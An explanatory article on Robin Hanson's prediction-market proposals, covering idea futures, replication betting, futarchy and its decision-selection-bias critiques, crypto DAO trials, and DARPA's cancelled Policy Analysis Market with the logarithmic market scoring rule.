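# Robin Hanson's advocacy of prediction markets and futarchy, and its influence on the rationalist and effective altruist communities

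## What were "idea futures", and what problem were they meant to solve?

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. Since 1988 he has argued that betting markets would give the public a more honest picture of expert opinion than peer review, committees or the press, and he later proposed that governments use such markets to choose policies. When he had the original idea, he was working as an artificial intelligence researcher and had studied physics and the philosophy of science.

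Some of the keenest readers of Hanson's proposals were rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and its members care about reasoning well and about the risks of AI. Effective altruists are people and funders who try to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. "Idea futures" is Hanson's name for prediction markets on disputed questions of science, technology and policy.

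### From a price to a probability

Hanson's 1992 article *Idea Futures* illustrates the idea with a coupon that pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. Suppose the coupon trades at 23 cents. Someone who puts the chance of a landing at 40% expects to gain 17 cents on average by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects to gain by selling, which pushes it down. The price at which buying and selling balance is the market's estimate of the chance, here about 23%.

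A bank sells the coupons in pairs for $1. One coupon pays $1 if the event happens, and the other pays $1 if it does not. The bank risks nothing because exactly one of them will pay. The official ruling on whether the event happened, called the resolution, determines which one.

Nobody landed on Mars by 2020, but that alone does not make 23% a bad estimate. The test is whether, among many coupons priced at 23 cents, about 23% pay out. Page and Clemen (2013) call such prices calibrated. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) also reviews theoretical reasons for caution about treating a price as traders' average belief. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, where traders do not mind risk and stake everything they have, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p², or 5% to 41% for the Mars coupon. If traders instead maximise the logarithm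 of their wealth and their beliefs spread evenly around the middle, the price equals the average belief.

Bürgi and his co-authors examined over 300,000 prices from Kalshi, the first prediction market with a federal licence in the United States. Events with higher prices happened more often, across the whole price range. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, so a price of 5 cents probably overstates the event's chance of happening.

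### Popular rather than right

Hanson (1990) makes the fullest early case for idea futures in *Could Gambling Save Science*, a conference paper that the journal *Social Epistemology* published in 1995. He complains that universities and funders reward academics "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. A reviewer who rejects a good idea faces no penalty, and a researcher who lost a job for backing an unpopular idea gains little from being able to say "I told you so" twenty years later.

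Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, some three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. Hanson supposed that some of Wegener's colleagues found it plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers. He thought the damage was worst where science touches public policy, because journalists seek out the scientists most prone to hyperbole and the views of ordinary experts go unnoticed. His argument rested on examples and the testimony of academia's critics, and he did not measure how often good ideas lose. He also acknowledged that informal reputation works well enough in experimental fields with quick feedback.

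Hanson proposed opening a betting market on each disputed question, treating the going odds as the current expert consensus, and expecting academics to back their claims with at least a token bet. Wegener could have offered to bet at odds that implied a 20% chance he would be proved right. His opponents would then have had to accept that figure, and what it implied about the value of his research, or bet money to lower it, because ridicule would not have changed the odds.

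The markets were also meant to pay for research. A funder would subsidise an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, and the subsidy would go to whoever moved the price towards the eventual answer. Hanson illustrates this with an invented story in which a science foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino and spends millions subsidising markets instead of choosing a researcher. Traders soon put the chance that the mass exceeds 0.1 electronvolts at about 5%. A company, Gung Ho Labs, estimates that two researchers could settle the question in three years for about $300,000. It runs the experiment, keeps the result secret, and concludes that the chance is at most 0.1%, while the market price is 4%. It bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%, and then publishes. After some months of persuasion the price has dropped to 0.7%, and the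 lab sells. It has made $400,000, about $100,000 more than the experiment cost.

Hanson does not give the size of the lab's stake, but it can be estimated from the prices. Coupons against a high mass cost between 96 and 97.5 cents and later sold for about 99.3 cents, a gain of roughly 2.5 cents each. To make $400,000, the lab would need about 16 million coupons, costing over $15 million, or fifty times the price of the experiment. If the lab had instead found that the mass was above the line, it could have started buying coupons for a high mass at 4 cents and sold them near a dollar, with a far smaller stake. The scheme therefore pays much more per dollar at risk for surprises than for confirming what most people already believe. That fits Hanson's view of who should get credit, though careful confirmation is a large part of science.

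### Slow and costly questions

Locking up that much capital for years would be ruinous if it earned nothing, so bettors can stake assets that earn a return instead of cash. A bank can split a share of General Motors into "one share if A" and "one share if not A", and the winner collects the share along with whatever it has earned. Hanson's 1992 article tells the story of a graduate student whose theory about neutrinos is dismissed by the local expert. In 1992 the student opens a market on the theory, to be judged in 2013, with stakes that earn 7% a year. He buys coupons for as little as 1 cent. Experiments begin in 2001, and by 2008 the price has reached 98 cents. He sells, making a profit of $700,000 on $20,000.

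Hanson designed the rules so that traders usually wouldn't need the judges. The judges' fee comes out of the coupons' value on the judging date, so holders have a reason to sell before then. Once everyone agrees on the answer, the last traders leave and the market closes.

Sometimes judging a bet would cost more than the market's fees could cover, so Hanson borrowed a device called an audit lottery. Suppose John and Mary have staked $10 between them on whether it will rain on Monday. The rules cap the judging fee at 10%, or $1, but the meteorologist chosen as judge wants $5. The bank therefore bets the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and no judgment is needed. If it wins, 10% of the $50 pays the meteorologist. The lottery leaves the average value of the coupons unchanged, and the judge has to work only one time in five. But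 it adds risk, and Hanson conceded that most people's dislike of very long odds limits how far the method can be taken.

Hanson thought that the price of a question that takes ten years to settle would move by around 1.5% a day, much like a stock, and that the question could attract the same mix of traders. But he acknowledged that when a question takes many decades, less news arrives each year, better-informed traders have less to earn, and a stubborn trader might keep the price wrong until the others give up. As a partial solution, he proposed using conditional bets to tie the big question to smaller ones that would settle sooner.

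### Markets on the future of technology

The 1992 article appeared in *Extropy*, a journal for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology. Hanson opened with questions he expected its readers to care about: whether cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) can work, when nanotechnology will arrive, and "When will A.I.s be bucking for my job?" He thought journals and newspapers treated these subjects unfairly. His advocacy was somewhat partisan. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, Hanson and his friends expected that people willing to risk money would side with their group against "knee-jerk academic critics". The mechanism itself favours no side, so the bets could also have gone against them.

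American law banned most such betting, so the first working version used play money, which players could not exchange for cash. In 1994 a discussion group at the University of Calgary read the *Extropy* article, and two of its members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, built a web game from it in their spare time. They announced a test version in September. By the following summer, about 1,200 players were trading some 150 claims on an allowance of $50 a week, the Los Angeles Daily News (1995) reported. A coupon on Colin Powell running for president, which he did not do, cost 21 cents. The game won a Golden Nica, the top prize of the Ars Electronica festival, and became the Foresight Exchange. On a 1996 web page, also titled *Idea Futures*, Hanson counted over 1,500 players and over 200 questions. He found the odds often too optimistic and expected real money to do much better. Even so, the game's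 record was respectable. Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points* describes an analysis by the computer scientist David Pennock and colleagues in which claims priced at 20 cents came true about 20% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 80% of the time.

The site's administrator, Kittlitz (1999), noted in *Status of Idea Futures Project* that the same software also ran a small real-money market for members of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The stakes were invested in a stock index fund, much as Hanson had proposed. Two claims about AI were added in 2000, according to the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). One was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, a mind copied from the structure of a particular brain; the best offers to buy and sell were 52 and 55. The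 other was that an upload would happen before 2030, with best offers of 20 and 60. A forty-point gap is barely a forecast, and a judge would have a lot to decide about what counted as "intelligence in a computer".

### The exchange of 1995

Three professors, Arthur Diamond, Stephen Dukes and David Levy, commented on the paper when *Social Epistemology* printed it. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) quoted and answered them.

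Dukes compared the proposal to commodity exchanges, which depend on standard contracts and heavy trading. Dukes argued that science would produce contracts "as numerous as assistant professors struggling to get tenure", and that nobody could run a reliable clearinghouse for them. Hanson replied that the right comparison was with other ways of funding research. With a subsidised market maker, a researcher who knows something can profit even if no one else ever trades. The subsidy then works as what Hanson called an "information prize", which is split automatically among the people who bring relevant knowledge first. This reply defends idea futures better as a way to fund research than as a way to measure expert consensus, since a price that one informed trader has set against a computer program may be accurate but hardly reflects a consensus of experts.

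Dukes and Diamond both worried that the reward might come long after the idea, at a date nobody can foresee. Hanson answered that someone has to carry that risk under any system, and that if the funder pays salaries, the funder carries it and the researchers have weak incentives. He leaned towards putting the risk on large laboratories that can raise capital. Judging by the sums in the neutrino story, they would probably have to be very large. Diamond also pointed out that the best-paid scientists, who would have the most money to bet, are usually the elite that Hanson complained about. Hanson doubted that the same people would earn the most under different rules, and said that he objected to unequal power only where it did not follow from productive work.

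Diamond's remark about language is harder to dismiss. Bets work best on propositions that keep their meaning, and scientific advances sometimes leave old hypotheses meaningless. Hanson agreed that this would cause problems and said only that it might do so for every other method of funding too. He also wrote that it was an open question whether better incentives would justify the effort of wording questions, judging them and following prices.

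In 1990, Hanson himself questioned whether enough people would care about idea futures. He admitted that fewer people follow science than football, but argued that a small fraction of the existing interest in science would be enough. Large real-money markets have since arrived, and sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026).

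### Betting on replications

Scientists have tried one part of the proposal directly, by betting on whether published results will replicate. A contract can pay out if a team repeats an experiment and gets the original result, so the bet settles within a reasonable time. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* credits Hanson with first suggesting markets on scientific studies, though he listed several earlier proposals for formal bets in science.

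In the early 2010s, psychologists repeated 100 published studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) gave researchers money to trade on whether some of these studies would replicate, before anyone knew the outcomes. If a final price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets correctly predicted 71% of the 41 completed replications, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders taken beforehand. Later markets covered 18 economics experiments and 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

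Over four such projects, the markets predicted 76 of 104 outcomes correctly (73%), and surveys predicted 68 of 103 (66%). Since only about half of the findings in such projects replicate, both clearly did better than guessing. But a gap of seven points on about a hundred studies could easily be luck. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), who pooled the data in *Predicting replicability*, concluded that markets and surveys can both draw out what researchers know. Discussion may work as well. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, small groups that discussed the claims were right 84% of the time, although on only 25 studies. Researchers evidently have a fair idea of which findings will replicate, but it is less clear that they need to bet in order to reveal it.

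These markets also tested the proposal under easy conditions. The organisers supplied the stakes, a fixed statistical rule settled each question, and traders did not have to fund experiments from their winnings.

### Does the money matter?

Hanson, like most economists, expected real-money markets to forecast better than play-money ones. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested this on American football in *Prediction Markets*. For 208 games over fourteen weeks in 2003, they recorded the last price before noon on game day on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and on NewsFutures, where they played for points and a few prizes. Favourites had an average price of 65.1 on TradeSports and won 65.9% of the time; on NewsFutures the figures were 65.6 and 66.8%. The average forecast error was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 without, a negligible difference. The researchers also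 entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human entrants, and at the end of the season NewsFutures was sixth and TradeSports eighth.

Emile Servan-Schreiber co-founded NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but Justin Wolfers had bet him a bottle of wine on the opposite outcome. A greater limitation is that the study covered football, which newspapers and broadcasters analyze so thoroughly that traders need to find very little information for themselves. The researchers acknowledged that real money may do more to make people search for information, while play money gives the most weight to people who have forecast well before, since nobody can bring in wealth made elsewhere. In football markets, the two effects may cancel out. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, found real money significantly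 more accurate for events outside sports, which are the kind Hanson's questions concern.

Later comparisons give mixed evidence on whether larger financial stakes make markets more accurate. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, reports that his play-money site Hypermind was 17% more accurate than the real-money exchange Betfair, but on only four political upsets in 2016 and 2017. In the 2024 American elections, according to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake, was right more often than Kalshi (78%) or the much larger Polymarket (67%), though the sites differed in many other ways. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets beat every poll-based model of the national presidential race that year. Kalshi's markets on single House districts did worse. They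 ran for only six days and drew little trading, so better-informed traders could not win much. An unsubsidised market on the mass of the neutrino would probably have the same problem.

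## What is futarchy, and would it choose good policies?

Hanson proposed idea futures as a way to inform the public about what is likely to happen. His second proposal, futarchy, would use similar markets to choose policies. His slogan for it is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and a bill would become law when market prices showed that traders expected it to raise that measure.

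In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces the idea to his 1999 article "Decision Markets", which explained how markets could advise decision-makers by forecasting the result of each option. He soon applied this to government in a short manifesto, *Futarchy*, and a long paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007), which sets out the whole design. He first drafted the paper in 2000, and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published the final version in 2013.

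The paper rests on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't gather information that people already have, that speculative markets are the best general way to gather it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has been rich and happy or poor and miserable.

To support the second assumption, Hanson cites markets that beat national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons and Hewlett-Packard's own sales forecasts in six of eight. In all these cases, the traders were forecasting something that their prices did not control. The first assumption is more doubtful. An import quota may survive because the firms it protects are well organised, even if everyone knows what it costs. Hanson grants that governments have other failings, but finds it hard to imagine them adopting bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew the policies were bad.

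### How a bill would become law

In a conditional market, the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money unless a stated condition comes true. In Hanson's example, a contract pays $1 if the Democrats win the 2008 election, and trades stand only if Hillary Clinton is the nominee. A price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance of winning with her, which the party could compare with the prices for her rivals. A decision market is a set of such markets, one for each option.

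In an example with invented numbers, a bill would abolish import quotas on sugar. Parliament has defined welfare as an index between 0 and 1 that combines income, health and leisure over the next ten years, and a contract pays $1 multiplied by the index. Contracts cost 62 cents in a market where trades stand only if the bill passes, and 60 cents in a market where trades stand only if it fails. In one set of rules that Hanson suggests, the difference has to be at least twice the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. If that gap is half a cent in both markets, a lead of two cents is more than enough and the bill becomes law at once.

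The exchange then refunds everyone who traded on the bill's failure. Ten years later, statisticians report that the index came to 0.65. A trader who bought 1,000 contracts at 62 cents in the surviving market receives $650, a profit of $30. She would have made the same $30 if the bill had done nothing and an oil discovery had raised the index to 0.65. Nobody finds out what welfare would have been if the quotas had stayed.

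Hanson adds several safeguards. Courts could strike down laws that violate basic rights. A second market could veto a bill if traders expected it to look harmful under the definition of welfare in force a year later, which would give parliament time to fix a faulty definition. Proposers would pay a fee, perhaps $100,000, and get it back tenfold if their bill passed. No single stadium would noticeably change a national index, so traders could approve a general rule that leaves stadiums to regional markets.

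Hanson wanted to start much smaller. A company could run markets in its own shares, conditional on whether it kept or dismissed its chief executive, and a central bank could do the same for interest rates. He estimated that launching such markets on the chief executives of the Fortune 500 would cost about $1 million (Open Philanthropy, 2014).

### Two coins

People with high levels of vitamin D die less often than others, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A high level therefore predicts a larger drop in the risk of death than a vitamin D pill would cause. Statisticians write P(A|B) for the chance of A among cases where B happens, and P(A|do(B)) for the chance of A if someone makes B happen. A government choosing policies usually wants the second number, while a conditional market pays traders for estimating the first. The two can differ because the decision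 to adopt a policy may reveal something about the outcome beyond what the policy itself would cause. Hanson calls the resulting error "decision selection bias".

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrated the problem with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all trades on the other. Coin A is the better coin to flip, given what anyone knows at the start.

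But suppose traders will learn the truth about coin B a day before the close. If B always lands heads, its price will jump, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and anyone holding B will get a refund. An early buyer of B can hardly lose at any price below $1, so traders bid its price far above A's.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, tried this with real traders. The site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, reports that coin B quickly rose to 90% and extra markets meant to close the gap failed to do so.

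In this version the bias doesn't harm the final decision. Once traders know what B is, they choose B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't, which produces heads about 84% of the time. The early price misleads only people who read it as the chance of heads if the organiser flipped B immediately.

Dynomight's other version can produce a bad decision. Each day the organiser has a one-in-thirty chance of closing the markets immediately and an equal chance of revealing the truth about B, so half the time the decision comes first. If B stays ahead of A until the truth comes out, a buyer of B breaks even at about 74 cents. That price keeps B ahead, so the organiser may flip the worse coin. The loss is trivial when B has a 59% chance of landing heads and A has a 60% chance, but by the same arithmetic B would trade above A even if B's chance were only 43%.

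The newsletter objects that the coin example is contrived, because traders rarely know the exact odds and few policies have key information scheduled for release just before the vote. This is a fair criticism of the example, but important news often does arrive while a government is deciding.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone after that makes a decision based on it. He advises against making decisions this way.

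Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, already list this problem. His first remedy is to let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, so that the price reflects their information. His second is to announce the time of the decision just before it is made. If nobody knows when the best time will be, he would hold a series of decisions, each with "wait" as an option. In the coin game, traders who knew that the truth about B was coming should value waiting at about 84 cents, more than flipping either coin now.

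Elections are harder, because voters keep learning until they vote. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines in *Mantic Monday* that the Democrats would always add three percentage points more to GDP than the Republicans. In his example, there is a 25% chance of an oil strike, which would raise growth under either party and make a Republican victory much more likely. Markets conditional on the winner then show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is a sign of oil. Alexander proposes a second layer of markets, in which people bet on what the first set of prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether oil has been found, so the forecast gap is the true three points. He acknowledges that facts still hidden on election eve could distort the result.

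*Decision Selection Bias*, a later post by Hanson, shows how the bias could lead a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss. Hanson also diagrammed other patterns of information and concluded that the problem was rare. The diagrams show that many patterns are harmless, but they do not show how often real decisions follow the harmful ones.

Even if no news arrives, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy may profit by causing a worse choice. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, cite a proof of this by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose option A would produce welfare of 80 and is priced at 79, while option B would produce 60 and is priced at 10. If the trader corrects both prices, A wins and she earns almost nothing. If she pushes A down to 55 and B up to 60, B wins, the exchange refunds her trades on A, and she keeps a large profit on B. Her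 scheme fails if other traders have the time and money to push A back up.

### The bronze bull

Some critics argue that the bias persists even when the decision depends only on prices. They imagine a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would slightly reduce welfare. But if traders believe the country would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, a contract conditional on approval will pay off mostly in good times.

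Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 80 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull would lower it by one point. Traders see a 70% chance of approval if good times are coming and a 30% chance if bad times are. Average welfare is then 93 if the bull passes and 86 if it fails, so the bull wins by seven points even though it does harm. A trader who sees that it is a waste can't profit from knowing this, because the approval contract is in fact worth 93. By the same logic, traders could reject a useful bailout because passing it would be a sign of trouble.

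The critics add that such a belief could sustain itself. A trader with private good news about the economy would buy in the approval market, because she expected her trades there to stand, and her buying would make approval more likely when the economy was doing well.

The argument depends on the 70% and 30% figures, which assume that the decision will reveal something about the economy that traders don't already know. If every trader's information is already in the prices and the decision follows immediately, approval reveals nothing new, good times are equally likely in both markets, and the bull loses by one point. Traders also have a reason not to follow the crowd when their own purchase could tip the result, because anyone who causes approval by paying too much is left holding an overpriced contract.

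The main question, then, is how much private information remains outside the prices as the decision approaches. Hanson would measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before it begins. This is hard to reconcile with his other safeguard, which requires a lead to last two weeks, or even a year under his most cautious rules, before it counts as clear. A long test protects against noise and manipulation, but gives news more time to arrive. The critics also note that the bias is worst when information is scattered among many people, which is when a market is most useful.

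### Deciding at random

Random decisions break the link between a choice and the reasons for it. Hanson thought adopting policies at random would be expensive, so he suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that markets had approved. This barely helps in the bull example. The approval price stays at 93, and the rejection price rises only from 86 to about 86.4, because ordinary rejections still far outnumber random ones. Random rejection works better when approval is almost certain. If 99% of similar bills would pass, random rejections outnumber ordinary ones by about five to one, and the rejection price becomes nearly unbiased. Hanson acknowledged that the approval price keeps whatever bias it had.

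A stricter design pays out only on decisions made by chance. Hanson proposed rolling two dice and, on a double one, flipping a coin to decide the policy. Prices conditional on the double one would measure the policy's causal effect. The critics reply that this would encourage manipulation. If officials settled 1% of contracts by coin flip and otherwise followed the higher price 80% of the time, a bad contractor who bid up its own price would have only a 0.5% chance of losing the money and a 79% chance of winning the work through the higher price. It could risk up to about 158 times the value of the contract and still profit on average.

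*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a known fix from Yiling Chen and colleagues. Traders profit from reporting honestly if every option has some chance of being chosen at random and payments grow in inverse proportion to that chance. A bet that counts only once in 200 times must therefore win or lose 200 times as much, on the same principle as Hanson's audit lottery. Pushing a price to a chosen level then costs as much on average as in an ordinary market. But traders would need enormous reserves, and a government would occasionally have to enact a policy that everyone expected to fail.

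### Money and values

Hanson argues that rich manipulators would mostly waste their money. If traders know that someone is buying for reasons other than information, they will sell to him until the price returns to where it was. If they can't tell, they will sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate his motive to manipulate. This makes prices noisier but doesn't bias them on average, and his losses will attract better-informed traders. Laboratory experiments gave this argument some support. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites newer evidence that manipulation can last a long time, especially in markets with little trading.

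Conditional markets may have trouble attracting the money needed to correct a price. The Manifold newsletter describes a contract that costs 50 cents, should cost 80 and has an even chance of ending in a refund. Buying it would return 30% on average, but if the money is tied up for five years, that barely beats a savings account paying 4% a year. Smaller errors would not be worth correcting. Hanson's answer, as with idea futures, is to let stakes keep earning returns in the meantime.

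Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. People often learn what they value by arguing about particular policies, and a legislator who wants a road could write the road into the definition of welfare. Hanson would have courts strike down such definitions, and admits that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* he argues that any consistent set of choices implies some way of weighing one goal against another. A single measure of welfare could therefore exist, though a parliament might still be unable to write it down.

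The statistician Andrew Gelman asked in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) which bill wins if markets favour two that conflict. Under Hanson's rule, a new law overrides any earlier law that conflicts with it. A better bill could replace a good one if someone proposed it and traders saw a clear gain over the new status quo.

### Trials

No country has tried futarchy, and most of the evidence comes from small or partial tests. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets where employees traded on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on Ford testing them. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit, which would be decision selection bias. But the cause is uncertain, because Ford never showed some features to customers and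 may have cancelled those trades instead of counting them as losses.

On Manifold, traders used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move in advance. They won 4–3, but random play would win such a match half the time. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on its author's randomised self-experiments and scores two of them, one on a time-management method and one on vitamin D. Random assignment removed the problem of telling causation from correlation, but two results are little evidence of how well traders forecast.

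Crypto organisations have gone furthest in putting futarchy into practice. Many are DAOs, organisations whose members hold tokens and vote on how to spend a shared treasury. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, used conditional markets to rank 23 candidates for grants. It funded the five that traders expected to do most to increase the total value of deposits on its network. That value also rises when crypto prices do, so growth after a grant would not show that the grant caused it.

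Other organisations, such as MetaDAO, judge a proposal by its expected effect on the price of their own token. The price gives them a ready-made measure of success and a quick result, both of which a national government lacks. However, *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people may still decide how to frame the question.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* uses hypothetical cases to show ways to exploit this design. In one, a DAO considers spending $600,000 on a marketing campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joins in, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. On average the DAO would lose $280,000. But if the news about the exchange is due during trading, the proposal will pass mostly when the news is good, and this can raise the conditional price enough for the proposal to pass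 before anyone knows whether the exchange will join. In another case, a company asks for $300,000 for work that would cost it $180,000. It spends $120,000 propping up the price, wins approval and never does the work.

A participant in Kleros, a crypto project for settling disputes, replied that traders would punish such proposals more heavily than these calculations imply. Someone had asked Kleros to hire him at an inflated salary, which might have directly cost 1 or 2% of the token's value. The participant would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the request had passed, because approval would show that the organisation was willing to overpay. In that case, decision selection bias would have protected the treasury. The original post still recommends that reviewers screen proposals before trading begins, but acknowledges that those reviewers could let through their own bad proposals and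 block everyone else's.

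## What was the Policy Analysis Market, and why was it cancelled?

In the early 2000s the American military funded the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), which would have let the public bet on the political and military future of the Middle East. It would have tested several of Hanson's ideas, including subsidised prices and bets conditional on what the government did. Two senators denounced it on 28 July 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before public trading had begun.

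### Who built it

Hanson worked on PAM as a subcontractor, although Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) described him as "the economist behind the idea". His *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* credits Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, with starting the programme. In 2000 Foster persuaded DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, to pay for work on prediction markets.

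DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001. In December it chose two small firms, each of which was to get $100,000 for six months' work. One, Neoteric Technologies, worked with professors at the University of Iowa. The other, Net Exchange, was founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard and brought in Hanson and his George Mason colleague David Porter. Its president, Charles Polk, named PAM. DARPA had meant to keep only one firm for a second phase worth $750,000 over two years, but more money became available and both continued.

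John Poindexter arrived at DARPA in 2002. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, when the administration secretly sold arms to Iran to finance rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress about it, but an appeals court overturned the convictions. DARPA placed Foster's programme, now named FutureMAP, in Poindexter's Information Awareness Office, and late that year he approved field tests, according to a news report that Indymedia UK (2003) reposted. Hanson writes that he never met Poindexter. Poindexter's office also ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search public and private databases for signs of terrorist plots. The Senate had already voted to cut off the office's money because of that plan before anyone in the Senate complained about PAM.

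### What people would have traded

The team first hoped to forecast instability around the world. The Economist Intelligence Unit was to judge afterwards how much instability each country had seen, but it charged a high price, so the team settled for eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, American military activity and American financial involvement. They would also forecast a few broader figures, such as world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. This came to about a hundred basic markets.

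Hanson thought the combinations mattered most. Traders could bet on how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect the neighbouring countries, and how all of this would affect oil prices. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from PAM's website that combines the questions of whether Jordan's monarchy would fall and whether the Iraqi regime would survive a month of war. The prices are in cents.

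| | Iraqi regime survives | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Overall, the monarchy has a 35% chance of falling. The chance is 60% (30 out of 50) if the Iraqi regime survives and 10% (5 out of 50) if it does not. An analyst would learn that traders saw the two events as closely linked, though, as with other conditional markets, the link need not be causal.

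### More prices than traders

Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, and traders have to set a probability for each. On an ordinary exchange, someone who wants to buy one combination must find someone selling the same one, which rarely happens when there are few traders. Net Exchange's first design had this problem. A dozen students trading on it for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure".

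The team then tried an automated market maker, like those Hanson had proposed for funding research. In laboratory experiments, six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices. Ledyard (2009), which Hanson co-wrote, compares the market maker with simple markets, a combinatorial market without a market maker, and people who reported their estimates individually. Hanson says the market maker was the most accurate.

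Its design came from Hanson's work on scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to how much probability they gave to what happened. A scoring rule gets a useful estimate from one person but gives no single answer when several people disagree, whereas a market can combine many people's views but fails when hardly anyone trades. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) combined the two by letting each trader replace the last trader's forecast, with a reward or penalty for the change, so that the system is a scoring rule with one trader and works as a market with many.

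In the version most people use, the logarithmic market scoring rule, the program keeps track of a single quantity:

C = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

Here qᵢ is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and each share pays $1 if that outcome happens. A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, it takes more money to move the price, and the sponsor can lose more.

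In a market on one yes-or-no question with b set to $100, both prices start at 50 cents and C starts at 100 ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who thinks the chance of yes is 60% buys yes shares until their price reaches 60 cents. The price of yes is exp(q/100) divided by exp(q/100) + 1, which equals 0.6 when exp(q/100) is 1.5, so she needs 100 ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. C rises to 100 ln 2.5, or $91.63, so she pays $22.31, about 55 cents a share. She makes $18.23 if the answer is yes and loses the $22.31 if it is no.

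If she is right about the 60%, she gains about $2.01 on average. Stopping at 55 cents would earn her only $1.50 on average, and moving the price to 70 cents would lose her 24 cents. Her best move is to set the price at the probability she believes. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states the general result, which holds for traders who are indifferent to risk and consider only the current trade. A trader who plans to trade again may do better by misleading the others first.

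The sponsor can lose at most b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. In this example, that is the original $69.31. If yes turns out to be right, each trader's gain depends only on how far she moved the price, so a thousand traders who together push it from 50 cents to nearly a dollar cost the sponsor no more than one trader who does it alone. For a single market covering all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no questions, the maximum loss is 100 ln 256, or about $555, the same as for eight separate markets.

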